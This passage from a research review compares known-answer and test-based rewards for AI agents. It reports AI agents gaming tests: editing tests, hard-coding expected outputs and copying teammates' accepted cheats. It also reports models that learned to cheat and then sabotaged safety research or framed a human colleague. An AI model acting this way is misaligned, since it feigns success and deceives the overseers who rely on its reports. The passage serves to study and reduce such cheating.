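It isn't clear which setting improved more, because the answer depends on how the gain is measured. In percentage points, the gains are almost equal, at 7.9 and 7.1 for the two models in the exploratory setting (MCP-Universe) and 7.8 in the imitative setting (GAIA). Relative to the starting success rate, the exploratory setting improved more, by 25% and 20% against 11%. But the agent's failures fell by about 30% in the imitative setting and by only about 11% for both models in the exploratory setting.

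A more basic problem with the GAIA score is that the optimiser had apparently seen the answers to the questions that produced the 81.6%. He and colleagues used the 142 text-only questions from the 165 in the public validation set and gave the diagnosing model the answers. They report success on the same validation set and describe no held-out questions. The instruction not to restate answers may have kept them out of the prompts, but the edits could still suit these questions better than others, for instance by recommending a kind of source that several of them happen to need.

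The MCP-Universe scores also come from tasks used in the optimisation, but He and colleagues tested transfer there by optimising the DeepSeek agent on browser tasks alone and then trying it on the other three domains. Success rose by 2.73 points on managing code repositories, 3.13 on 3D design and 1.82 on web searching, where the gain is a single task out of 55. When the optimisation included web searching tasks, success on them rose by 14.37 points. Much of the gain in the main results therefore seems to depend on optimising on the same kind of task, or on the same tasks. There is no matching transfer test for GAIA.

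Known answers also influenced the exploratory setting, because the MCP-Universe checkers that use them helped to decide which edits survived.

A fair test would run TPGO on GAIA twice, once with the final answer shown to the diagnosing model and once without, and score both resulting agents on new questions. The optimisation, the starting agent and the model would stay the same.

### Turning answers into reference paths

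A wrong final answer shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, uses known answers to find the mistake. Before optimisation begins, the researchers give the agent each training question with its answer and up to five tries to produce a trajectory that reaches that answer. A second agent checks that the trajectory uses the tools and works through the evidence instead of just repeating the answer. Trajectories that pass become reference paths.

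When the agent later attempts a question without being told the answer and fails, an optimising agent compares the failed attempt with the reference path to find the earliest action where they diverge, assuming that this action led to the later errors. It then groups similar errors and edits the harness. Each edit must pass a check for leaked answers. It also must not lower accuracy on the current batch of 40 tasks, or reduce the number of tasks solved by more than one on either of the two previous batches.

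Unlike the GAIA experiment, this one has separate training, validation and test sets. On an in-house Huawei dataset of questions about cloud networks, accuracy with Qwen3.6-27B rose from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without reference paths it reached only 57.8%, which is 29.1 points lower. Removing the grouping of errors lowered accuracy by 18.3 points. The two losses add up to more than the whole improvement of 43.5 points, so the components depend on each other and their contributions can't be added.

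The 29.1-point difference may also overstate the value of reference paths. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, uses no reference paths and edits only the prompt, yet it reached 65.3% on the same dataset. HarnessEvolve without reference paths scored lower than GEPA, so it may be a weak baseline. The full method beat GEPA by 21.6 points, and some of that lead could come from the fact that it edits tools and code as well as prompts.

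On public datasets, the lead over the best competing method is much smaller. It is 2.9 points on SearchQA (question answering with a search engine), 2.0 on OfficeQA (reasoning over documents) and 1.8 on SpreadsheetBench. Jiang and colleagues ran the ablation only on the cloud network questions, which require the agent to choose and combine several skills. Finding the first wrong step may be unusually useful on such questions.

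The version without reference paths still used correct answers to identify failures and accept edits. The ablation therefore compares two ways of using answers and does not show how well the agent would do with execution feedback alone. It does suggest that a known answer is more useful when it helps locate a mistake than when it only marks an attempt wrong.

Reference paths can also be wrong when the agent writing them already knows the answer. An agent that knows the invoice count is 17 could adjust its script until the output is 17, and end up with the two bugs that cancel out. The second agent might well accept this path, because the first would have opened the files and used the tools.

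### Rewards for resembling the correct patch

Among methods that update a model's weights, the closest to copying is a reward for resembling the *gold patch*, the code change that a project accepted as the correct fix. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on bug fixes from GitHub, because running real projects' tests takes a lot of computation and many projects lack a working environment to run them in. The gold-patch reward requires only a text comparison.

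A wrongly formatted attempt receives a reward of −1. Any other attempt receives a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function, which finds stretches of text that the attempt's patch shares with the known correct patch. Training uses GRPO with 16 attempts per problem.

A similarity reward can score a wrong fix above a correct one. Suppose the correct line in the invoice script is `if due < today:`. The line `if due > today:` reverses the meaning, but the function gives it a similarity of 0.93 because only one character differs. The line `if today > due:` is equally correct but gets 0.60. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage a model from exploring other fixes that work just as well.

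The reward still improved the model a lot. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people have checked. Given the right files and one attempt, the model fixed 5.4% of the issues before training and 34.8% afterwards. Much of this improvement came from better formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's edits were in the required format, compared with 95.6% after training.

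A better baseline is another copy of Llama that Wei and colleagues trained to imitate worked examples generated from the same collection of fixes. It got the format right 96.2% of the time and fixed 29.6% of the issues. Training with the similarity reward beat imitation by 5.2 points, even though both methods depend on gold patches. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on the patch, so the model is free to find its own reasoning.

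The imitating model also scored lower than the reward-trained model on MATH, a mathematics benchmark that tests other abilities, but most of the gap came from how the models formatted their answers. Under the stricter marking, the original model scored 63.2%, the imitating model 54.0% and the reward-trained model 73.7%. Under more lenient marking, the scores were 70.9%, 71.7% and 73.7%.

SWE-RL's training reward did not use execution, but its best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, depended partly on it. The system generated 500 patches for each issue and ran tests that the model had written to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

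Wei and colleagues also tried a stricter reward of 1 for an exact match with the gold patch and 0 for anything else. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because there are many ways to write a fix. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt earns 0, so it needs partial credit to learn, even though partial credit sometimes favours wrong patches.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a language model's judgement of whether two patches do the same thing worked better than training with their text similarity. Text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, while the model's judgement remained useful even for patches that looked quite different. *Satori-SWE* (2025) similarly found a learned reward model more effective than string matching.

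All these comparisons are between rewards that don't use tests. Comparing similarity with tests directly would require training the same model on the same issues, once with each reward. Masud and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 papers, advise developers to use tests as the main reward for fixing software issues whenever tests exist, and similarity only as a supplement. That advice seems right for the reversed comparison above, which a test with one overdue invoice would catch.

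### Adding a judge to the tests

Tests give the same score to a patch that nearly works and one that edits the wrong file. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add a learned judge that reads the whole trajectory and estimates the probability s that the patch resolves the issue. The reward is

- 1 + s if the tests pass,
- s if the agent finishes but the tests fail,
- s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish.

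A patch that passes never earns less than one that fails, but attempts with the same test result can now earn different rewards. Trained with this reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 54.8% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. On four other benchmarks of software and command-line tasks, training with the combined reward produced scores 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than training on tests alone.

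The judge learned from trajectories that Shum and colleagues had labelled by running tests, so its score predicts the test result and adds no independent knowledge of the correct fix. This result is therefore not evidence for combining execution with known answers. The judge can still help by distinguishing between attempts that all fail, and perhaps by giving a sound patch some credit when a faulty test rejects it.

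Training on the judge's reward alone worked about as well as training on the tests alone on the four other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge's reward led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later, as one would expect from a reward that is informative but sometimes wrong.

A judge can be good at picking the best of several attempts, which is how judges are usually chosen, and still ruin training. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that improved success by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick the best attempt. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The second judge was worse at separating right from wrong attempts overall, and its probabilities were about three times further from the truth. These flaws matter more in reinforcement learning because it uses the scores of all the attempts, while picking a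 winner only requires the best attempt to score highest. On the four other benchmarks, a model trained with a poorly calibrated judge scored between 8 and 15 points below one trained on tests alone.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method that uses the gold patch to judge attempts. The model being trained is also the judge, and it sees the gold patch only when judging. It picks the better of two attempts at the same task, but only if both passed the tests or both failed. The main experiments compared only failed attempts, on criteria such as whether the agent searched the right part of the code and made plausible edits. The comparisons add between −0.15 and 0.15 to a failed attempt's reward of 0, so no failure can earn as much as a pass.

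After 270 training steps, Qwen3-14B's average success on SWE-bench Verified was 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% with added bonuses based on a judge's rankings. After 400 steps, the averages were 32.1% and 34.7%. For Qwen3-32B, they were 34.4% and 35.5%. The gains are small, and the reported spread covers repeated evaluations of each trained model, not repeated training runs. Still, success was higher with the judge's bonuses in all three comparisons and on a second benchmark. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the gain probably comes from the judge's rankings and not merely from breaking ties.

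The judge's bonus may affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, and the judge gives one of them 0.15, another −0.15 and the rest 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.075, so the favoured failure gets an advantage of 2.0. When two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets 1.73. Wu and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts the average of the other attempts and does not divide, which would give the favoured failure 0.17. The judge's influence on hard tasks therefore depends on which formula is used.

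It is unclear how much the gold patch contributes, because the judge keeps it in all the main ablations, which change how rankings become rewards and which attempts the judge compares. Running the method without the patch would come close to the comparison that the Alibaba experiments lack, because the tests would stay the same and only the judge's access to the answer would change.

### Self-correction with and without the answer

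The same question arises when a finished model revises its own work. Early studies reported large gains from asking a model to review an answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several of these studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model never saw the answer, but the program ended the revision as soon as the model got it right. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of revision:

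| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Revision, stopped when correct | Two revisions without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Models often replaced right answers with wrong ones on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) when the known correct answer wasn't available. Accuracy can't fall when it is available, because the program prevents the model from changing a correct answer.

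Even the gains with the answer available need not involve much correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had made two different random guesses among the other four whenever it was wrong, it would have found the right one half the time and scored 87.9%. It actually scored 89.7%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from extra guesses and a program that checked them against the known answer.

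These models are old, and later ones are better at revising. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested a range of self-correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and found that they can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from additional correction methods, which took a lot of time. A plausible explanation is that these models already check themselves while producing their first answer.

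### When execution feedback helps revision

Feedback from running an attempt can replace some of the missing knowledge, but how much it helps depends on what it contains. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 machine learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle and 10 NP-hard problems, such as finding a long circuit through a network. Each attempt at a Kaggle task returned an error message or a performance score. For the NP-hard problems, a program checked whether each proposed solution was valid and measured its quality. The models worked either with or without a record of their earlier attempts and results.

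GPT-4o did better with the record on 18 of the 20 machine learning tasks after 20 steps, but on only four of the ten NP-hard problems. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. A score that rises after a change suggests which direction to continue in. A message that a path visits the same point twice identifies an error, but fixing it may mean rearranging much of the path. The models often discarded the old solution and started again instead of fixing the broken part, as a person would have.

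GPT-4o is an extreme case, though. Across all 19 models, the record helped in 62% of the comparisons on machine learning tasks and 57% of those on NP-hard problems. The gap is wider among the ten larger models, mostly proprietary ones, at 69% and 56%, and slightly reversed among the nine smaller models, at 53% and 58%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, did better with the record on only six of the 20 machine learning tasks but on eight of the ten NP-hard problems, where its share of invalid solutions fell from 58% to 38%. So a plain error message can help a weak model avoid invalid solutions, even if it gives little information about how to find a good one.

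Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, included newer models and removed the problem of incomplete feedback. The models had to write text under constraints, such as an exact number of words or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation and, for length, the number of words to add or delete. The models could revise up to eight times.

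Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft didn't explain them either, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 15.8% when both revised the same Qwen drafts to an exact length. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program's instruction was anything from cutting ten words to adding 20. Models that failed often went back to drafts they had already submitted.

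Better feedback may therefore change little for weaker models until they learn to act on it. The strongest models now follow complete and correct feedback almost perfectly on these short writing tasks, so feedback quality matters more for them. Real software tests usually give less complete feedback than a word count does.

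## Experiments in which agents can cheat an execution check

A pass alone doesn't show whether an agent solved its task or got around the tests, so researchers build tasks where they can tell the difference. In some, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In others, the agent can either solve the task honestly or take an easy shortcut, and researchers use a separate check that the agent can't alter to see which it did.

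The most common cheats are editing the tests, exiting before the tests run, and *hard-coding* the test cases, which means recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In more elaborate cheats, a program might return an object that counts as equal to anything, or track how often a test has called it and change its answer accordingly.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. To make each task impossible, a language model either changed one expected output or added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered task that the correct patch or an empty patch could still pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their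 instructions were to stop and report any flawed test they found.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered output, but the LiveCodeBench agents had fewer tools, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

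The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often agents cheated on LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the next loosest dropped the instruction to pass the tests. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time on contradictory tests. The strictest prompt told the agent to examine the tests critically, to stop if it found a flaw, and not to tailor its code to the tests. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

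Agents also cheated less when they could end a task by submitting a phrase to request human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Restricting access to the tests involves a trade-off, because honest agents use them too. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept most of the benefit for honest work. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Allowing repeated submissions raised average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised average cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

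### Tasks that an honest solution can pass

An agent might cheat only because it can't pass honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* therefore distinguishes the ability to fake a pass on an impossible task from the tendency to take shortcuts when an honest solution is available, which is arguably more worrying.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in *EvilGenie*. The agent's folder contained most of the test cases and the script that ran them, and the agent could edit both. They kept some test cases hidden, looked for edits to the test files, and had language models judge the final code. They then reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

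On the 145 problems with clear descriptions, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded test cases on one problem, and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once, although its solution was correct. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions on 21% of the problems, such as a program that solves small cases correctly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because they could be honest best efforts. In three cases, such a program passed even the hidden tests.

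On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. These numbers are very small, but they fit the pattern that agents cheat more when honest solutions don't pass the tests.

The comparison also helps explain why cheating rates measured with planted shortcuts do not apply to ordinary work. Suppose an agent cheats on 50% of impossible tasks and 1% of solvable ones. If 2% of its everyday tasks are impossible, it cheats about 2% of the time overall, and if 20% are impossible, about 11%. Every task in ImpossibleBench is impossible, while an everyday user doesn't know what share of their tasks are. The prompt and the agent's access to tests can change the rate just as much. These experiments can show that a model can cheat, and how its behaviour changes when one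 condition changes and the rest stay the same.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how cheating is defined. ImpossibleBench counts an agent as cheating if it corrects a wrong test after being told not to touch the tests, though Gabor and colleagues consider such a correction arguably desirable. Counting only programs that pass the tests also misses failed attempts to cheat, such as some of Claude Code's hard-coded programs in EvilGenie, which covered only a few test cases and failed the rest.

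### Games with a hidden score

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games from 2017 that test for the same problem without any code. Some of them give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text and tested four models on them without telling them the goal or the rules.

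In one game, a short path runs through a forbidden area that a supervisor sometimes watches. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. All four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the supervisor rather than exploiting the supervisor's absence.

In a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow and earned a visible reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by going around the track. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a bad strategy even by the visible reward, although it looks like a classic cheat. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Some of the apparent cheating in these games was probably confusion about the task.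 Confusion also produced a good score in a game about accepting shutdown, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. That reward rose while the hidden score stayed flat or fell. They attribute this to the models already being able to earn some reward early on, so that they settled on what worked before trying the safer strategy. The simple model of GRPO-style training shows the same tendency, since a solution gains the most when the agent already uses it often.

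### Seeing another agent cheat

Agents increasingly share their work, so one agent's cheating can serve as an example to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The agents worked on impossible problems from ImpossibleBench, and the instructions always forbade cheating and offered a way to abort.

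Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's previous code and marked it as accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% of the agents cheated. In a follow-up experiment, Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

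In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That contrast probably overstates the effect of the example, because teams with a cheat in the file may have been working on problems that invite cheating. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the cheats. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

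| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. GPT-5.6 Terra was also less affected than the other two models in the table. These results may not hold for other models from the same developers, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

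An accepted cheat shows the next agent that cheating is allowed and how to do it. The apparent permission matters, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note to the file saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance. The rate was still high, which suggests that the working code itself was useful to agents that could not pass honestly. In another experiment, a second model reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the file also cheated.

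Warnings worked better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

All the models had fixed weights, so these experiments test the influence of examples and instructions, not of training. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The influence was weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes: the figures were then 39% and 32%. Harness optimisation also stores past successes for later use, so it might pass on cheats in the same way, but Vaid did not test that.

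### Training that rewards cheats

Researchers studying training need to know the true result of every attempt as well as the reward it earned. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the agent must combine given numbers to reach a target. The agent writes its expression in one file, a second file tests it, and the agent can edit both. Training rewards any attempt that passes the test file, and a separate calculation shows whether the expression is correct. Training also gives a small reward for format.

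Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. The researchers then collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers often do, kept all those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples kept were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat. After being trained to imitate these examples, the models still almost never cheated. When they were then trained with GRPO, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat.

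This is expected if GRPO can only strengthen cheats that already occur occasionally. The copied examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that discovered cheating without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. The share of cheats in the examples mattered too. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after the original mixture, but reached about 80% when Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller example set and raised the share of cheats to 5% or more.

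The cheating spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that a monitoring model classed as cheats rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to tamper with a test file, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the visible test cases, so they had learned more than one specific exploit. How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on some exploits made GPT-OSS models more likely to use exploits they hadn't been trained on, whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

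Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their side effects differed:

- Removing the cheats from the examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.
- Penalising detected cheats during training also allowed honest performance to keep improving.
- Forbidding cheating in the prompt damaged honest performance. With the stricter wording, it fell to zero.
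- *Inoculation prompting*, which asks the model to use the loophole during training and drops the request afterwards, nearly eliminated cheating in use. Honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

Even the largest penalty left a cheat with a reward of 0.25, compared with 1 for an honest solution and 0 for an honest failure. If a group of eight attempts contains four honest solutions and four cheats, GRPO's usual formula gives each cheat a score of −1. But if the group contains one cheat and seven honest failures, the cheat scores 2.65, the same as without the penalty, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the reduction in reward. A partial penalty therefore works only if the agent often finds honest solutions, and it would do little on impossible tasks.

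Reference paths can also help limit cheating on an execution check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game and added a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, for resembling the way people solve the problems. Training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating. With the added reward, cheating was minimal and accuracy almost matched that of a model trained on the true result, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheats. This contrasts sharply with the result from the copied o4-mini examples, but those only prepared the model for training, while the human demonstrations influenced the reward throughout. The method still depends on demonstrations that are mostly free of cheats.

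### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also learn to deceive or sabotage in situations unrelated to tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported it in models that learned about possible cheats from their prompts or from specially written documents and were then trained on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The models later sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

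*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent, averaging 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests in the most affected of these runs.

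The average misbehaviour rate reached 12.8% for an Olmo model that had learned about the cheats from documents, but most of this came from a single test in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. The model did so 65% of the time. Some models misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reward training, and a comparison model that couldn't cheat also misbehaved slightly more, so it is hard to know how much of the misbehaviour came from learning to cheat.

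Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on impossible LiveCodeBench problems with several working cheats. Misalignment scores rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Some runs also tested whether describing the cheat differently could prevent this misalignment. The training prompt in those runs said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case". The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission has no reason to associate cheating with breaking rules.

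The permission apparently has to be given during training. Jose and Stastny gave other copies of the model about 56,000 documents describing cheating as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. These models spoke favourably of cheating even when challenged. After the same reward training, however, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had received neither the documents nor the permission. The documents were meant to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, but they may have strengthened it.

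Other results for inoculation prompting are less encouraging. The UK experiments found no clear benefit, although Golechha and colleagues agree that low misbehaviour rates and wide error bars make those results hard to interpret. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the method can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Their models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning.

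Mixing in harmless examples had a similar weakness. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless examples, it misbehaved on less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but on 22% of the same questions when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. These experiments trained models to copy examples, without rewards. The problem was smaller but still present when the models learned from their own outputs, as they do under GRPO.

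### When the tests are merely incomplete

The faults in ordinary test suites are often subtler than planted shortcuts, which are obvious and usually work every time. An agent that isn't trying to cheat can still pass such a suite with a wrong patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how often wrong patches pass, and cites a controlled comparison in which the effect on training was very small.

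In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a small Qwen coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. In five training runs, the model earned reward for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem. In five others, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same between the two groups.

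On 292 new problems, the models trained on the larger test sets scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. In the preregistered analysis, the upper limit of the gap was 0.75 points, well inside Zhang's preset margin of 1.5. The upper limit was also inside the margin for two other small models. The new problems used the same kind of tests as the larger sets, which should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on those sets.

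About 9% of the attempts that the weak tests rewarded failed the larger test set, and nearly half of those contained real bugs. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or its time limits. The share of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating. On the problem that produced the most confirmed bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the models were not repeating a single trick learned in training.

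The main difference from Countdown-Code is that editing one file there passes every problem, whereas a bug that the tests miss on one MBPP problem usually doesn't help with the next. Most rewarded attempts were also correct. The rewards therefore did little to favour the bugs during GRPO training. The result also goes against the prediction that models trained against one set of tests should do worse on another, at least for small models, short problems and fairly brief training.

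The comparison had a limited ability to detect harm, though, because training improved both versions by only about two points on the new problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. There was also a hint of damage on the 47 new MBPP problems whose original tests were known to be weak, where the models trained on the larger test sets led by 1.6 points. But Zhang had not planned this analysis in advance, five problems accounted for most of the gap, and the other two models did not clearly show the same result. In a longer run of 800 steps, the share of false passes still did not grow. These results don't cover larger models that can open and edit their tests, since those models have shortcuts that the ones studied here lacked.

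## Experiments on reasoning, guessing and variety under final-answer rewards

An agent rewarded for its final answer can earn reward through unsound reasoning, a lucky guess or a memorised answer, even though it usually has no test file to edit. Most experiments on these problems use mathematics questions and logic puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the known one.

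### Whether the model uses its written reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measured two properties of a model's written reasoning before and after GRPO training.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is about whether the reasoning affects the answer. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer immediately. They compare p_k, the probability of the model's original answer at that point, with p_T, its probability after all T tokens:

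CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives 17 a probability of 0.9 from the start of its reasoning about the invoices to the end. CIR is then 0, because the reasoning didn't change the probability. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms). If the probability stays at 0.1 until the very end and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37. A model that finds the answer early and then checks it therefore scores lower than one that finds it late.

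*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. Neither CIR nor SR tests whether the reasoning is correct.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

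To find out whether reasoning improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning was on average about 5 points more accurate. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

It would be easy to conclude that the low-scoring puzzles simply don't need written reasoning, but another experiment suggests otherwise. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both measures had ended near 0 and first trained the model to copy worked examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. The examples contained the reasoning but left out the separate final answer. After GRPO training, the approximate results were:

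| Worked examples copied first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
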